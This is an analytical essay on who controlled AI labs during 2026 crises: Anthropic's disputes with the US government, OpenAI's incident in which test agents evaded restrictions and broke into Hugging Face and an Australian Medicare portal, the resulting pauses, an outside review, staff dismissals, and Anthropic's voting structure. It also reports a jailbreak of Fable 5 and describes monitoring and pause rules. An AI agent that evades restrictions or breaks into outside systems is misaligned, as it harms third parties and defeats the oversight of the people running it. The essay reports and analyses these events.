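An AI lab's assets also differ from a bank's. A bank mostly owns loans, which borrowers must repay to whoever lawfully holds them, so a copy of the paperwork is worth nothing to a thief. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on, are valuable to anyone with a copy and enough computers to run it. A receiver could take legal control of the weights but could not undo a copy made earlier.

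Keeping staff matters at a bank too, though it is usually less urgent than at a lab. The FDIC offered SVB's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay, and most of the bank kept running, but First Citizens soon sued the British bank HSBC for hiring more than 40 of SVB's former employees. A lab's researchers could have offers from several rivals within a weekend, and a temporary pay rise might not keep them. A guarantee removed the SVB depositors' reason to leave because they only wanted their money. Higher pay from a receiver would not do the same for researchers who object to the people now in charge.

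## Anthropic and the US government, February to July 2026

A government can control a company by withholding permission, without owning it or putting it into receivership. The US government used this power against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February it ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude AI models. Anthropic still did not drop them. In June the government restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company complied within hours by taking them offline worldwide.

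### The Pentagon's demand

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed record of the first dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By mid-2025, Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that choose and attack targets on their own).

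In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the clause in every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have breached a policy he had just announced.

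Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as indispensable to it.

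Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Both sides could do without the contract. Its $200 million was small for a company that investors valued at more than $900 billion by June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, Hegseth said he had plenty of others, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon soon after the break. Hegseth's threat was serious because he could also drive away customers who had no part in the dispute, which would leave Anthropic much worse off without a deal.

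### The "supply chain risk" designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from its compute, because Amazon and Google, which supply it, also sell cloud services to the military.

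The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower, excluding Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed to protect military computer systems from sabotage by an "adversary". Before using this law, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He also made a second designation under section 4713 of title 41, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief. In court, the government's lawyers gave up most of the wider ban, accepting that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

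Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The "approval role" was an arrangement that let officers phone Anthropic to ask for an exception to its two limits. Anthropic offered this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier in the middle of an operation.

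The talks continued after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The same day, the news site The Information published a memo in which Amodei had told his staff that safeguards in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon were "safety theater". The two sides didn't reach an agreement. The leak may have hurt the talks, but the court record doesn't establish why they failed.

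### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in two courts, because each rests on a different statute. In California, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had punished it without a prior hearing, and had broken section 3252. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Lin's order permanently blocks the measures she had suspended but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

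On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

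Lin had found one such incident less persuasive. It involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Lin and the appeals court disagreed more about how much proof to demand. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own model and found none, while the appeals court thought the president and the defence secretary should weigh the risks.

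The appeals court is right that an army shouldn't have to depend on a supplier it distrusts. But the Pentagon could have solved that by no longer buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer argued (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The supply-risk designation also damages Anthropic's reputation and limits what its other customers can do with its models.

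On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. For now the second designation stands, so the military cannot use Claude and contractors cannot use it in their work for the military, but other agencies can use it. In September Anthropic was offering its Fable 5.1 model on its government platform, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

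### The June order

In April Anthropic shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of organisations, warning that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely. On 9 June it released two versions of a single successor model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

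A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up what the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes as voluntary collaboration between AI companies and the government on releasing advanced models. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble* (2026), by the news site Axios, an unnamed Anthropic source said that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had explicitly approved it. Unnamed administration officials claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order.

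Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its cloud supplier, raised the alarm. On Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). At 1 p.m. on Friday the government told Anthropic to withdraw both models. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, says that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to removing anything. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

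At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including people in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

His order did not cover US citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. the company had cut off everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

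Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported, in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that he pointed to the risk of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia using the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* largely reconciles the two accounts by explaining that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence but did not say which military intelligence uses the models made possible. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details and that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally.

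### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. In more than 99% of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often.

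On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex to his letter. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the controls, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, but only for customers the government had approved.

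Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems and fix them, to help write standards for later models, and to alert officials to malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

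- It will give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and tell the government about them.
- It will provide staff and a significant amount of compute for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

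None of these gives the government a formal veto over a release, and the published list does not set a minimum testing period.

### A security case without a clear process

The government had good reason to worry about Fable 5, since Anthropic itself had warned how dangerous the underlying capabilities were. If the safeguards had failed, a foreign intelligence service could have exploited the failure within hours. Suspending the model was also reversible, unlike a successful attack. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest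 AI models*.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same code, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic had a stake in the result, so its tests deserve some suspicion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Katie Moussouris, an outside specialist who read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though the National Security Agency may have had evidence it has not published.

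The objections to how the government acted are stronger. Kessler confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to tell a company by letter that it now needs a licence. By comparison, the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors needed the consent of three authorities.

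The legal basis is also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law in a way that an expert told Reuters was unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, because users receive the model's answers but not its weights. The government could respond that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the bureau's approach, and the senior Democrat on the committee objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead, and it had little reason to challenge the controls in court once Lutnick had withdrawn them.

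Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a fair and transparent process set out in law. The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggested. Suspending the model over a weekend while experts checked Amazon's report would have been defensible, but an open-ended ban that did not tell the company what it had to fix is harder to defend.

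### Who decided inside Anthropic

Amodei appears from the public record to have led Anthropic's side of the Pentagon dispute. He negotiated by email with Michael, met Hegseth and issued the refusal. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended the meeting with Hegseth.

Amodei's role in June is less clear. Lutnick addressed his first letter to him, but the later ones went to Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, who had met Lutnick and led much of the technical discussion. Wingrove and Metz's sources said Amodei took a "hands-off role" to reduce friction, while an Axios source said he never stepped aside. He may well have left the talks to Brown and kept the final decision.

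None of the court rulings, published letters or company statements describes a vote by Anthropic's board on either dispute, or any action by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. The board probably discussed both disputes, given the stakes, but companies rarely publish minutes, and no public record shows whether the directors chose the policy, approved it or were only told about it. On 12 June they had little more than four hours between the government's first call and Lutnick's letter.

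Some evidence suggests that staff influenced Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers "complicated Anthropic's efforts" to strike a deal after the clash, but did not name them or describe what they did. The claim is plausible, because leading researchers are scarce and could easily find work elsewhere, and Amodei wrote to his staff about the dispute within hours of the break. But he had already published similar views on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January, so the researchers probably did not have to persuade him to refuse, though they may have left him less room to compromise.

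### Control by permission

The government took no shares in Anthropic and no board seats. In 2008 it had demanded nearly four-fifths of the insurer AIG in return for a loan, but in 2026 it could control Anthropic without lending it money, because it could stop the company from selling its best models. This kind of control costs the government little and does not make it responsible for the company's debts or staff.

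Withholding permission works better for stopping a company than for making it do something. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its two limits on Claude, but ended up without the model. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have let the government compel Anthropic to supply it, but he did not follow through. In June the government asked for better safeguards, which Anthropic could provide without giving up a principle. Refusing would also have been much riskier for the company than in the Pentagon dispute, since defying the order could have led to criminal penalties.

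Some real authority over releases, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, moved to the government. Anthropic still formally decides whether to release a model, but it has promised officials early access to the most capable ones, which improves the government's chance of learning the facts before it has to decide whether to object. Officials have also shown that they can take a model off the market in an afternoon. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme.

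On 26 June OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The Commerce Department did not have to impose the controls it had used on Anthropic. Its leverage over both companies depends partly on a reading of export law that no court has endorsed. If a court rejected that reading, the department would lose its quickest way to stop a release, and labs could more easily refuse its requests.

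## OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 and the power of its researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's newest models off the market with a single letter, but no government is known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything. OpenAI slowed its own work twice, and its main public accounts do not name the people who made those decisions.

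### What leaders knew, and when

Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble almost two months before the company understood what was happening. In late May, an internal team noticed agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) getting around their restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand this in early July, when they were dealing with a related security problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

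Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security staff did not find evidence that their own models were responsible until 20 July, after another internal alert. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the incident had caught OpenAI officials unaware.

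Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or event | Who acted, on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff notice agents evading restrictions | An internal team |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a test and let it run | On-call staff |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and restarts its tests | Incident responders |
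| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the break-in and stops the test | Security staff |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model chiefly responsible | "OpenAI" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a slowdown in training | "We" |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI announces a second pause | "OpenAI" |

The public record is less detailed about the more important decisions. Teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the response began, but the record does not show when Altman or the board first heard about the incident.

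In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI's leaders had formal authority over the tests in June but lacked the information to use it, so real authority lay with whoever was on call. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. That was probably the most consequential decision of the affair, and nothing suggests that an executive took part in it.

### The slowdown in August

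OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

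If the evidence held up, Astra would reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level, and the company had never before paused any development over safety.

The dates only partly support the impression that this was a pre-commitment that worked. OpenAI says it determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as the announcement implies, it had begun by 4 August, before that finding. Early test results may already have suggested such capabilities, or the break-in alone may have prompted the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is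 hard to reconcile with an announcement that listed the incident first.

OpenAI reviewed its paused research projects one at a time, giving priority to safety research, and let some restart once they met new rules on isolating and monitoring models. The largest training run had to wait until smaller runs had tested the safeguards and provided more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as intended. It was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI did not say publicly how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

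Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios cautioned that nothing guaranteed they would, and that market pressure would influence whether they did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the slowdown.

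Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. In its August posts, OpenAI mentions moving staff to security and alignment work but gives no total for compute. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. That is a substantial amount, but it applies only to monitored work, so we can infer little from it about how OpenAI divides its compute overall.

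### Eighty-four days before Australia heard

After the July incident, OpenAI searched billions of old test and training runs for similar behaviour. It found that on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on government emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach (counting from 18 June) and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for about 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the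 prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

OpenAI has some defence for its late notice. It had to find one episode among billions, and it saw no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Australian agency also took days to pass the news upwards. But by 12 August OpenAI had already been through a public crisis over the same kind of behaviour, so it could hardly have thought the matter routine. Hashim (2026) argues in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* that the late notice was more troubling than the break-in.

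OpenAI came to agree with much of the criticism. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and said it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) describes this as an admission that the company had botched its response. OpenAI later told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

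Hugging Face had already announced its breach, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet for long, and it came forward within a day of making the connection. OpenAI took at least four weeks to come forward about Services Australia, which did not know that anything had happened. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a lab discloses faster when someone else already knows part of what happened.

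### The second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to Beijing News, which cites the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, an alert went off within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours. In June, responders had let a suspicious test continue.

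OpenAI then paused training and testing of its latest models, and any use of them that involved tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the pause to a growing number of reports of agents going rogue.

OpenAI described the September episode as less serious than the earlier ones, which makes it a surprising reason for a broader pause. Albanese had revealed the Medicare breach only two or three days before the pause became public. His announcement probably influenced OpenAI, although the company may have learned to act sooner.

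No public record shows who ordered this pause or what had to happen before it could end. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so development evidently did not stop for long.

### What the board's safety committee did

The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, is the part of OpenAI's board with the clearest responsibility for an incident like this. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the committee was overseeing the review. According to the technical report, OpenAI handled the investigation and repairs through its "established safety governance processes". In these processes, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to management, and the committee provides independent oversight for the board.

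"Oversight" could mean anything from directing the investigation to listening to a briefing. There is no public record of the committee or the full board voting on either pause, on restarting training or on releasing Astra. On 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman in a letter when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He requested answers by 24 September, but neither side appears to have published any.

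Until OpenAI publishes what the committee recommended, there is little reason to credit it with either pause. An effective committee might leave little record of its influence, because managers who expect a veto tend to change their plans before it comes. Management's decision to pause could even be a sign of that influence, but a committee that approved whatever it received would leave the same record.

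### METR's review

Pressure for an outside account began almost immediately. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI then brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

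Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Blumenthal objected to this, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI agents over several weeks. They suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June, but a review of one week in July could not establish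 whether it had.

OpenAI has so far been more open about its models than about its management. METR reached its own conclusions, but it depended on OpenAI for what it could examine, and its review was about the models' behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an examination of why staff let the June test run, or why the warning from late May never reached the right people. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those questions. WilmerHale did examine people's decisions after Altman's dismissal, but OpenAI published only a short summary.

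### A new rule for stopping a run

OpenAI's most important change to decision-making authority is its plan to centralise incident response. In the technical report, OpenAI promises to set rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond, and to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart.

Under a rule already in place, a monitoring system that raises an alert of the most serious kind pages safety, security and research staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, when someone had to make a case for stopping a test. Pausing by default suits a short deadline, because staff may not be able to work out what is happening in half an hour.

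The rule gives researchers and engineers on call real authority that no director could exercise in the time available. But OpenAI "expects" a pause rather than requiring one, so an engineer may hesitate to interrupt an expensive run. In September the reviewers took two and a half hours to end the run, although that alert may not have been in the most serious category. The power to restart a run matters at least as much as the power to pause it, and OpenAI had not yet said publicly who would be able to restart one.

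### Staff dissent before the dismissals

Researchers also tried to influence OpenAI's broader direction, where they have no such rule to rely on. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. Brockman has also backed Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The donations caused a dispute among OpenAI's staff. Because Brockman was spending his own money, employees who disliked the donations had no company decision to appeal and could only complain or leave.

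After the July incident, a letter about slowing work on the most capable AI models drew wide attention. It seems to have come mainly from outside the labs. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit to Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, where the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler works. The same post says the letter partly united the leading companies and campaigners for a pause, and mentions a conspiracy theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it. Since the companies' managers seem able to accept the letter, it is weak evidence that their staff forced them to do anything.

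By mid-August, several senior safety people had left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team. Axios also listed Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Their reasons may have differed, but their departures left the remaining safety staff with fewer senior colleagues to speak up for them.

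### The three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides.

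OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

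In a letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, which had reported on the subject on 1 September. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access, and said current employees were now afraid to speak.

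These accounts can be partly reconciled. Korbak's job was to share information with an outsider, but OpenAI could still have had rules about what he could share and how, and he could have broken one in good faith. However, OpenAI has published no evidence of a violation, and it is the only party that can. A company that wants its staff to cooperate with auditors should be able to say, at least in general terms, what cooperation is forbidden. Otherwise, a cautious employee will tell the next auditor as little as possible, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

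### Why three researchers had less power than 750

Wang urged her former colleagues to "take a stand", but no walkout followed on the scale of the one threatened in 2023. Researchers were no easier to replace in 2026, and rival labs still wanted them, so the scarcity of researchers doesn't explain the difference.

In 2023 the staff had a shared demand, a job offer from Microsoft and a financial reason to revolt. In 2026 they had a financial reason not to, because OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market and a public revolt over safety could have reduced the value of their shares. They also could not judge the charges against their colleagues, because they did not know what the charges were.

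Executives also make it harder for the kind of coalition Emerson describes to form when they dismiss a few people at a time for reasons that others can't check. The dismissals would have this effect even if OpenAI didn't intend it and the three had broken its rules.

### Executives, researchers or the state?

Executives came out of the incident with the most control. As far as the public record shows, management decided how long to pause, what METR could see, when to tell Australia and whom to dismiss. OpenAI says the pauses cost it money and delayed its research, so its executives did not get everything they wanted. But they set the terms of the pauses and could change them later.

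Researchers gained a say in stopping a dangerous run in its first half hour, but they lost some of their ability to object to anything larger, or at least some confidence that they could do so safely. Time quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and Blumenthal repeated the passage. Outsiders learn of such incidents only if employees are willing to talk.

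Governments had little influence at the time, mostly because they knew little. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so a government that reviews only releases would not have seen it. Senator Blumenthal could send OpenAI a letter with questions, but the company did not have to answer.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Australia set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If these efforts establish when the board learned of the incident, who ordered the pauses and why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, the state may gain more power from the incident than the executives did. That would take months or years,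 though, while OpenAI's responders now have 30 minutes to act.

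## How the labs' present rules would hold in a crisis

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule for emergencies, but most rules that determine who controls a lab cover slower matters, such as electing directors and issuing shares. How well these rules would work in an acute crisis depends on the lab's structure. A trust and seven founders share control of Anthropic, a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI researchers work inside larger companies.

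### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before the company's stock market listing, describes five classes of shares. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters put to all shareholders together.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
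| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. Class F and Class A holders elect the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board.

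Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic says they hold no equity and take no share of its profits. Cory Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, wrote that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by the pseudonymous blogger loops.

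In late October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can influence a decision only by advising on it or by choosing the directors who supervise it.

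The founders' extra votes are the first that Anthropic's leaders have had, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of the seven founders can direct its votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If four founders support a proposal that Class A holders oppose by 80 to 20, it passes with about 60% of the vote (the founders' 50.1% plus a fifth of the remaining 49.9%).

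If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and the same proposal fails by 80 to 20. Public shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided, and can't win otherwise. A group of seven founders would fail to reach a majority only if someone abstained, but once one has left, the remaining six could split three to three.

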